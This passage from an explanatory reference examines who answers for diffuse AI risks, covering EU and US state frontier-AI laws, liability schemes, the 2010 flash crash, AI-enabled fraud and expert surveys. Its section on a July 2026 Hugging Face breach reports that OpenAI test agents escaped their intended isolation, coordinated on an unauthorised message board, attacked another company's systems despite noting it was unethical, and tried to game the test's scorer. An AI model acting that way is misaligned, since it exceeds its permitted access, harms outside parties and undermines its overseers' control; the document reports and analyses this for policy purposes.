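This reasoning is most convincing for a shared fault, because the developer made the thing that contains it. It's less convincing for petty fraud, because a developer can refuse suspicious requests and close accounts, but the fraudsters can move to another company's model. Competition pressures developers to be less cautious, so a duty on one developer helps only if it binds its rivals too.

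### The European Union's rules on systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most developed duties of this kind. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model and the customers who use those products. The definition doesn't require an attacker or intent to harm.

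The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and one factor it considers is the model's reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. Reach matters for process risks because even a model trained with little computing power can do great harm if many people rely on it.

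Providers of these models, usually their developers, must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

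The details are in a Code of Practice that providers may sign and use to demonstrate compliance. Schwab and colleagues point out that the code binds only its signatories. A full legal presumption of conformity would require a harmonised European standard, and nobody has yet produced one for general-purpose models.

Chin lists the four systemic risks that the code names:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
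- loss of control over an AI system
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

All four listed risks concern what a model might do or help somebody do. Manipulation comes closest to a process risk, since a model could influence millions of people, each only slightly. The list omits errors that many users share, cascades between different companies' systems, a society's growing dependence on AI, and races between developers. Chin's own selection of catastrophic risks adds gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, which partly address these omissions.

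The code also covers risks beyond the four named ones. According to Schwab and colleagues, its wider catalogue includes major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors. Chin notes that, under the code, providers should also consider whether a risk could compound, cascade or be hard to reverse. A conscientious provider could therefore look for a fault that might stop hundreds of hospitals at once. It would have more trouble assessing a cascade that also involved its rivals' systems, because it can't test those, and it has little commercial reason to look for the problem.

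These rules probably would not cover the grid's forecasting system, a specialised product whose danger comes from its wide use rather than from advanced capabilities. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which depend on what a system is used for, fit it better. But a regulator applying those rules could find the product acceptable for each operator without considering what would happen if all of them bought it.

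### Three American states and the single incident

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's presumption. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

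The definition of catastrophic risk decides which harms these duties cover. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public database of AI policy, the developer's activities must "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". Either must be "arising from a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

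- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois have followed this model. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeats the threshold of "more than 50 people or more than $1,000,000,000" and the phrase "a single incident". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes Illinois's definition as "virtually identical" to those in California's law and New York's RAISE Act. An earlier version of New York's law had a higher casualty threshold, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). It required 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion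 in damage.

The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer has followed its plan, but the plan still concerns catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

Suppose criminals use AI to commit 1.2 million frauds in a year, each of which costs the victim $1,000:

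1,200,000 × $1,000 = $1.2 billion

SB 53 covers theft "by false pretense", so fraud can count. Together the frauds pass the $1 billion threshold, but if each fraud is a separate incident, none comes close to meeting the definition, because each reaches only a millionth of that amount.

A prosecutor might argue that the frauds formed one incident, especially if a single gang had run them all. SB 53 does not define the word "incident" on its own, so the argument isn't hopeless, but the drafting history counts against it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed a July draft that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law omits "scheme" and "course of conduct", and a court could reasonably infer that legislators meant to narrow the law's scope.

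Human involvement is a second obstacle. The model must have acted without meaningful oversight, and it has not if the criminals choose the victims, send the messages and collect the money. Only a largely autonomous fraud operation would meet that condition.

Even a rule that added up all the frauds might miss the total if it were applied to each developer separately. If the criminals divided their work equally among four companies' models, each company would have contributed to frauds worth $300 million, well below the threshold. Someone would also have to add up the frauds across companies.

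A shared fault falls outside the definition for a different reason. If a bad forecast caused a blackout that killed 60 people within an hour, the blackout could easily count as a single incident, but the forecast isn't a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. A slow loss of human influence wouldn't count either, because it might never produce an incident.

The narrow definition has practical advantages. If regulators added up every loss connected with a widely used product, the total would pass $1 billion once 100 million people had each lost slightly more than $10. Developers could hardly plan for a threshold that any successful product might eventually cross. A workable rule would need to define which losses count together and over what period.

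European financial regulation already requires banks and other financial firms to add together technology failures with the same root cause, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They found no such provision in SB 53. The EU AI Act recognises that harm can spread at scale but, in their view, gives regulators no practical way to detect a pattern of incidents.

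Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria, which include a step for grouping related incidents, on ten cases. In one, people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image scored too low for an international response, but the images qualified as a group. However, when the researchers applied numerical scales, the case did not reach the required severity in any one category of harm. Grouping incidents therefore solves only part of the problem if nobody has agreed how to measure the harm. The same criteria would group the 1.2 million frauds only if someone could show that they had a common cause, such as the same weakness in a model's safeguards.

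### What other governments require

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that currently have no frontier AI developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Their data run to 30 July 2026 and cover risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting.

They also looked for rules on dangers that arise from the structure of a market, such as dependence on a few model providers. They counted a rule only if it directed "an identified actor" to assess or keep under review a danger that came from the AI systems concerned and could seriously impair a sector. That actor may be a regulator and need not have caused the danger. The test fits the fourth position well because it requires somebody to answer for a risk even if no one caused it.

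Few rules of this kind exist. Only two of the risk-assessment provisions involve monitoring the market itself, and both come from a 2024 review in which Britain's competition authority committed to monitoring partnerships in the industry. That commitment is useful, but it doesn't oblige suppliers to do anything.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have some provision for assessing large-scale risks from AI, but only the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia have put one into binding law. Of those four, only the EU and South Korea place binding duties on model developers. Brazil's rules apply to courts that adopt AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, and Australia's apply to suppliers of internet services.

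Governments instead place the duty on a public authority in 46% of the risk-assessment provisions. None of those provisions specifically requires the authority to assess a model before release. Fewer than a quarter of all the risk-assessment provisions require the assessor to share the results with a named authority. A developer could therefore discover that thousands of customers depended on a weak product, write a careful assessment and not share it with anyone who could act on it.

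These figures probably make the EU look somewhat stronger than an independent test would, because Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU's own law. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the whole world. They also studied what the rules require, which may differ from what happens. For example, a Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even when it has no legal force.

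### Paying for harm when nobody can single out the culprit

Regulation sets duties in advance, while liability makes somebody pay after an injury, and the prospect of paying can encourage caution. The victim ordinarily has to show who caused the injury, which is difficult when many companies sold similar products.

The California Supreme Court faced this difficulty in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour that she blamed on it. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't discover which of them had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made her mother's pills.

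Under market-share liability, each company that made a drug pays damages in proportion to its share of the market. A company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000 of $1 million in damages. It might not have caused the harm in a particular case, but over many cases each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done, because they all made the drug to the same formula.

When fraud victims can't tell which model wrote the messages that deceived them, market-share liability would divide the damages among developers according to their market share. A developer whose model refuses most requests from fraudsters would pay as much as one of the same size whose model refuses hardly any. Developers would also have too little reason to prevent fraud. If a developer with 10% of the market prevented frauds worth $100 million, its own bill would fall by only $10 million. If the fraudsters moved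 to a rival's model, the developer would save nothing.

The method works better where companies sell nearly identical products or build on the same underlying model. It solves only the problem of a victim who cannot identify the company responsible. Someone who has lost political influence because thousands of organisations automated their decisions has no comparable injury to bring to court, and a judge could not use market share to divide the blame.

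A government can also drop the requirement to show which company was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of liability for cross-border AI harm, compares ways of doing this. Under strict liability, a company pays for certain kinds of damage even if it was careful. A pooled fund goes further and pays victims without requiring them to identify who was responsible. Tran's precedents include vaccine-injury compensation schemes and international conventions on nuclear accidents, where the state may step in once losses exceed what private insurers can cover.

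Every large developer might pay a levy into such a fund for the fraud victims. If the levy depended only on revenue, a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one of the same size. A levy based on safety test results would encourage more caution, if the tests predicted real harm reasonably well. If taxpayers contributed too, they would be covering a private company's risk. Tran asks what would justify this for AI, which doesn't clearly provide a public good the way vaccination does.

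Insurance can also spread the cost, and insurers have begun to test policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements. But insurers depend on customers not all claiming at once. Suppose each failure in the earlier example of 1,000 firms costs $1 million. If the firms' models fail independently, the insurer almost never has to pay more than $30 million in a day. If the firms all share one model, average claims are the same, but the insurer has to pay $1 billion on about one day in 100.

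An insurer that understood the risk of many firms relying on the same model would charge more to firms that relied on the most common one, which would give them a reason to diversify before anything failed. The insurer would need to know which models each firm used, including those hidden inside other companies' products.

Slow damage is even harder to insure. Tran observes that insurers cope best when they can identify the victims and measure the loss. Complex, gradual and widespread risks, such as environmental decline, already exceed what insurance markets can absorb. The later stages of accumulated misuse or gradual disempowerment would be far more like these risks than like a chatbot's error.

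Lawmakers disagree about whether to expand or limit liability for AI harms. The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, partly to help people who struggle to prove how an AI system harmed them, and member states must apply the new rules from December 2026. The EU did not adopt a separate directive on AI liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published its safety plan and a transparency report.

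That protection would matter a great deal for process risks, because nobody intends the combined harm and a developer may have been negligent without being reckless. Victims would then have to bear the loss themselves or recover it from someone other than the developer.

### Can a developer assess effects on a whole society?

Some critics think the law puts the duty in the wrong place. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that harm comes from the way technology, people and institutions interact, so a developer who studies only the model will miss much of it. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on a new flood control system for New Orleans. But weak public services and other failing infrastructure had contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths along with the broken levees, and a better levee would not fix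 those problems.

Developers also can't predict everything people will do with their products. Long conversations with chatbots have weakened the effect of safety training in ways that filters for individual answers did not address. Companies also tend to fit new duties into their existing routines. A developer with many engineers will probably run more technical tests, even when the danger depends on a hospital's staffing.

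The essay therefore recommends that deployers, the organisations that use AI, assess the risks of particular uses but "not systemic risks". It also recommends that governments bring in outside experts, because neither developers nor deployers have all the knowledge they need. A hospital is better placed than a model developer to judge whether its doctors could manage for a day without the AI.

But the hospital can't see that 99 others depend on the same product. If every deployer assessed only its own use, all 100 assessments could be accurate and nobody would have examined the shared fault. The essay acknowledges that managing risk requires a view of interactions that no single developer or deployer has.

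Supporters of duties on developers also reply, according to the essay, that companies have far more money and technical expertise than governments. Some scholars therefore consider it unrealistic for anyone else to take the lead in finding and reducing the risks. Developers can act on some dangers without understanding society as a whole. Car manufacturers, for instance, must allow for failures that result from "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even if the contract forbids such use. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be required to design for foreseeable fraud without having to predict its effect on public trust.

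The disagreement shrinks if the law divides the work according to what each organisation can know. The supplier of the scan-reading system would test its updates and tell the ministry which hospitals used the product and which other companies' models and computers it depended on. Each hospital would assess what an outage would do to its patients. The ministry would combine this information and look for hospitals that used the same AI and were counting on one another's spare beds.

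## Whether a responsible actor can usually be found

The law can give duties to a supplier, its customers and a ministry only if their conduct makes a difference to the harm. People who would make organisations answer for a process think it usually does, and that a process without a culprit is often one that nobody has investigated properly. People who would reduce vulnerability instead doubt that finding a culprit changes much, because the conditions that produced the harm remain. Three questions help to test who is right in a particular case:

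- Did anyone intend the harm?
- Could any one party have prevented it?
- Would restraining that party prevent the next case?

Intent matters because threats and punishment work on people who choose to do harm. A party that didn't intend the harm but could have prevented it may still warrant a legal duty. Asking about the next case guards against scapegoating. Suppose the first operator to fail in the grid example had skipped a routine check. Prosecuting it might be fair, but the other operators would still share the faulty system.

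Whether a responsible actor can usually be found depends on who counts as an actor. If governments count, somebody could have prevented almost any harm, because a parliament could have banned the activity. This section counts only people and organisations whose own actions contributed to the harm. It also seems fair to judge them by what they could reasonably have known at the time.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

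On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It regained nearly all of that in the next fifteen minutes, and no economic news explained either movement. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within about four minutes.

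Staff at two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) reproduces its central passage. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of "E-Mini" contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. It was selling the 75,000 contracts to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.

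The company used a program set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had earlier sold as many contracts by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batch. They soon began to sell, and their trading raised the total volume. The higher volume made the program sell faster, even though longer-term investors had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

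A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates the feedback. Suppose other business amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, including the first sale. The program's own sales then settle at:

Sales per minute = 900 / (1 − 0.09 × k)

The program sells about 990 contracts a minute if each contract changes hands once, about 1,640 if each changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. Above about eleven times, sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The arithmetic is the same as for a cascade of failures among firms, with 0.09 × k in place of R.

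Contracts did change hands quickly. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of the volume during 14 seconds near the bottom of the crash. They traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Orders to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). News reports widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market (CNNMoney (2010)). The official explanation had many critics, including the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts traded (Fortune (2016)).

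Almost five years later, in April 2015, police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near London's Heathrow Airport. The US government prosecuted him for alleged "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. His sell orders allegedly pushed prices down so that he could buy cheaply, for a profit of roughly $40 million. In a complaint quoted by Nautilus, the CFTC claimed that he had "directly contributed" to the crash.

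Sarao first faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016)). A judge in Chicago later sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in jail, and prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them so much, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

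How much Sarao contributed to the crash is still disputed. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-Mini market to the millisecond. They found an unusual build-up of sell orders before the crash that was consistent with spoofing, but those orders were so far from the current price that they should have had almost no effect. They consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They argue that even if it would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. They favour the official explanation that a large, badly executed sale in an already weak market caused the crash.

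Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to Sarao's distant orders, because outsiders don't know how those programs worked. His guilty plea is good evidence that he spoofed, but it doesn't settle whether he helped cause the crash, because defendants often accept a prosecutor's version of events in return for fewer charges. The British judge who handled his extradition also doubted his alleged role in the crash. The judge added that the crash fell on only one of the 400 trading days in the American case (Fortune, 2016), so most of the accusation would have stood without it.

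If Sarao did cause the crash, that would be more alarming than if he didn't, because it would mean that one fairly small trader could briefly wipe out nearly $1 trillion in market value, and that somebody else could do it by accident. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another crash depended on the balance between fast traders who use up the available orders and investors who trade on what shares are worth, and convicting one spoofer barely changes that balance.

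The mutual fund company more plausibly could have prevented the crash, because it had sold a similar amount more slowly before. But it had no obvious reason to expect such a violent reaction, and a rule that bound only this company would not have stopped another large seller from doing the same.

The prosecution still improved enforcement against market manipulation, even though it partly treated a process as the work of one culprit. Sarao showed investigators how to recognise cheating in market records and helped the government reprogram its detection software. Prosecutors then charged more than a dozen other people with spoofing, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. To protect against another crash, the American authorities relied on trading halts and other market-wide rules.

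### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

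Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The intrusion looked like a crime by an unknown perpetrator for five days, until its source became known and it turned out that nobody had meant to commit a crime.

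*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an investigation at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

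No single agent ran the operation. The most prominent coordinator sent only about 10% of the work assignments during the periods when it was active. Some agents wrote in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but took part anyway.

The two main accounts differ slightly on motive. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places more emphasis on agents that cheated by looking for solutions online, though it also describes their efforts to satisfy the scorer. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing mark, but their effort was wasted because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around.

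Neither account reports that a person ordered the attack, and OpenAI says "no human directed" the agents' actions. The agents planned the attack and recognised that it was wrong, so someone could argue that they intended it, but that doesn't help much in deciding who should answer for it. A court can't fine an agent, and deleting one would have left hundreds of others at work.

OpenAI, by contrast, was well placed to prevent the breach. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

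The choice of tasks also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. If the agents had been able to give up on an impossible task without penalty, they might have had less reason to look elsewhere.

The breach therefore falls outside this reference's definition of a process risk, for the same reason as the Uber crash. Many interactions produced the harm, but one company ran all the agents and could have stopped the test.

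Several authorities have since tried to hold OpenAI to account. In September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless to continue testing after the behaviour was discovered (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law, asking the court to make the company change how it tests its models. He alleges that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI's agents were involved in at least 80 other cyber incidents (Grande 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged these incidents to investigators but had made only 27 of them public (*Bang California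 kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a summary of NBC News reporting by the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP).

OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It also says that every large AI developer faces such risks and that the lawsuit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem, according to Inc. Russia. That is a poor defence if OpenAI ignored its own warning signs, but the argument is stronger when applied to prevention, because OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. Stricter testing at OpenAI would prevent repeats there but not at a less careful rival.

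A few days before Bonta sued, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together and asked for a halt to further AI development, as the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reported. Bonta's case requires proof of what one company knew and did. Public Citizen's lawsuit addresses future incidents more directly, but the halt would restrain companies that had no part in the Hugging Face breach.

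### AI-enabled fraud

The difficulty with fraud is the number of culprits. Police can in principle identify and arrest each one, but no single fraudster could prevent the combined damage by giving up crime.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. These figures cover all kinds of internet crime, whether or not the criminals used AI, and leave out victims who never complained.

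AI's share of such losses is hard to establish. Someone who receives a convincing email usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. Even a complete count of frauds that involved AI would exaggerate its effect, because some would have succeeded without it, and nobody can directly observe how much of the loss would have occurred anyway. In a hypothetical case where criminals used AI in frauds worth $8 billion and three-quarters of those losses would have occurred anyway, AI would have added $2 billion in losses.

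Suppose that 1,000 gangs each commit 1,200 of the 1.2 million frauds in the earlier example. If police break up one gang and the others take over three-quarters of its business, 300 frauds are prevented, or 0.025% of the total. If banks delay suspicious payments and so stop 5% of all frauds, 60,000 are prevented, or 200 times as many. In this example, a rule for banks would prevent far more fraud than finding another culprit, even though the banks committed none of it.

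Arrests could still matter a great deal if they broke up a gang that committed half of the frauds or supplied the software that other fraudsters used. Investigators have to find out how concentrated the fraud is before they can tell whether any one culprit is worth pursuing.

The table compares the three cases.

| | Did anyone intend the harm? | Could one party have prevented it? | Would restraining that party prevent the next case? |
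|---|---|---|---|
| **Flash crash** | Sarao intended to manipulate prices, but there is no evidence that anyone wanted a crash | Possibly the mutual fund company, by selling more slowly | Probably not, because another large sale could start the same feedback |
| **Hugging Face breach** | Neither main account reports a person who ordered it | Very probably OpenAI | Largely at OpenAI, but not at other developers |
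| **AI-enabled fraud** | Each fraudster intends a theft, but not the combined damage | No, unless one gang or supplier dominates | Hardly, because other fraudsters carry on |

Three cases are too few to show whether a responsible actor can usually be found. Investigators also had unusually good evidence for two of them. Exchanges had recorded every order on the day of the flash crash, and OpenAI gave the outside investigators more than a thousand complete transcripts of its agents' work. A slow loss of human influence over the economy would leave no comparable record, so a responsible party might exist but would be much harder to identify.

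### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a general version of this difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to ask about each official separately, looking at whether the person's action or failure to act contributed to the outcome and whether the person acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top, since leaders often don't know about or control what their subordinates do, and of blaming the organisation as a whole, which lets everybody in it escape blame. More than one person can be responsible for the same result, and an official can't avoid all responsibility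 by pointing out that somebody else would have done the same.

At OpenAI, for example, the warning signs reached different people. One team saw the message board in May, and others handled the incident in July. Perhaps nobody had both the information and the authority to stop the tests. A court can still hold the company liable and leave its managers to work out who should have told whom. Thompson would probably object that individual employees might get off too lightly, but this arrangement has obvious advantages for prevention because it gives managers a reason to improve communication before the next test.

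Trading programs from many firms contributed to the flash crash, and no single organization controlled them all. Fining any one firm would not have made it responsible for how its program interacted with the others. Only a market-wide rule could make firms responsible for those interactions.

Competition between AI developers is an even harder case. A developer that becomes less cautious can say that a rival would otherwise have released the same system first, and in the earlier payoff table that would be true. On Thompson's view the developer is still answerable for its own choice, which seems correct as a moral judgement but doesn't change the payoffs.

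### Whom experts hold responsible

A large survey suggests that experts can name responsible organisations for most AI risks, even those without a culprit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

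The survey covered 24 types of risk, and experts rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They also rated how responsible seven kinds of participant were for addressing each risk.

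Experts rated developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks. Members of the public affected by AI were among the most vulnerable, but experts gave them only minimal to moderate responsibility.

This is a different sense of "responsible" from the one that applied to Sarao. Saeri and colleagues' definition combines an obligation to lead efforts against a risk, the skills and resources to do so, and a causal contribution to the harm. A regulator can score highly without having caused anything. In that sense, somebody is nearly always responsible for a process risk, because a government can give someone the job. A party that could end the danger by restraining itself is much rarer.

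The combined definition also limits what the survey can show. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask separately who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive. An expert who gave developers the top rating for a risk may have thought they caused it, or only that they had the money and staff to deal with it.

Experts' estimates for every risk fell when they assumed pragmatic efforts, but they still gave five risks a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe. The estimates were 12% each for dangerous AI capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% each for inequality and unemployment and for the centralisation of power. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' comments attributed much of the remaining risk to "structural dynamics". The largest developers benefit from economies of scale in computing, access to powerful models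 brings further advantages, and commercial and political power reinforce each other. Safeguards inside a model would not change these dynamics, so Saeri and colleagues look to competition policy and labour protection instead.

A risk can persist even when people are responsible for it. Experts expected cyberattacks to continue, for example, because there will always be more attackers, just as there will always be more fraudsters.

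Experts put the chance that competition between developers causes a catastrophe at about 17% under business as usual but only 7% with pragmatic efforts. This surprisingly large drop doesn't necessarily mean that races are easy to restrain, because the second scenario assumes that companies and governments make the effort, and in a race the difficulty is getting them to make it. Saeri and colleagues also described these efforts only briefly, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a binding treaty.

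The probabilities may be unreliable. The participants specialized in AI risk but had no proven record as forecasters, and people who agree to take such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreements about the responsibility ratings largely normative, so better data on how AI causes harm would not resolve them.

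Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many organisations share a duty and so none of them carries it out. Experts gave top ratings to both developers and governments, and each can weaken the other. A developer under pressure from its rivals may lobby for looser rules, and a government that wants its own companies to win may agree.

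## Whether calling a risk a security matter improves the response

A government that wants its own AI companies to win might still slow them down if its security officials advised it to. Supporters of calling AI risks a security matter hope for something like this, while opponents expect the same officials to advise the government to race harder. Both sides are predicting how people will respond to the label, so evidence could in principle decide between them.

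Three effects of calling a risk a security matter are measurable. Budgets, staff numbers and hours of parliamentary debate show whether the risk gets more attention and money. Treaties and shared inspections show whether states cooperate more. An outsider can also check how well the policy response fits the cause of the harm. When dozens of power grid operators depend on one faulty forecasting system, for example, a second supplier would address the cause, while a new unit to hunt for foreign hackers would do little about it.

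Calling a risk a security matter can increase funding while diverting it from the original problem. Suppose the government spends $10 million a year looking for shared faults in the grid's software. The energy minister, worried about these faults, calls them a security threat, and the budget rises to $30 million, but $25 million of that goes to looking for hackers. Total spending has tripled, but only $5 million now goes to finding shared faults, half the original amount.

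It is hard to isolate the effect of calling a risk a security matter, because officials tend to do so when the danger is growing or the public is already alarmed. For example, if a budget rose to $30 million after officials applied the label but would have reached $20 million anyway, the label added only $10 million.

### Ten attempts to speak for humanity

The broadest evidence on cooperation comes from *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the doctoral dissertation of Nathan Sears, who had earlier proposed a security policy centred on human survival. It examined ten attempts to persuade the great powers that something threatened all of humanity. In each, people with a reasonable claim to be heard, such as scientists, described a threat to survival and proposed extraordinary action. Sears counted an attempt as a failure if states did not respond well enough to reduce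 or remove the danger.

The last column of the table is a rough classification and does not come from Sears.

| What the attempt concerned | Result | Who produces the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **International control of atomic energy** | Failure | A few states |
| **Spread of nuclear weapons** | At least partial success | A few states |
| **Biological weapons** | At least partial success | States, and possibly small groups |
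| **Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight** | At least partial success | A few states |
| **A ban on nuclear weapons** | Failure | A few states |
| **Ozone hole** | At least partial success | Many manufacturers and users |
| **Global warming** | Failure | Almost everyone |
| **Climate emergency** | Failure | Almost everyone |
| **Loss of biodiversity** | Failure | Almost everyone |
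| **Artificial intelligence** | Failure | Depends on the danger |

Sears found a common pattern in the failures. Some people described the danger as a threat to humanity and others as a threat to the nation, and the national view prevailed. After 1945, for example, many scientists wanted an international body to control atomic energy because the bomb endangered everyone. Governments were more afraid of losing an arms race, and by preparing for one they gave each other more reason to be afraid. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Sears's main explanation for failure is that when national security dominates, rivalry pushes the great powers to put their own power ahead of human survival.

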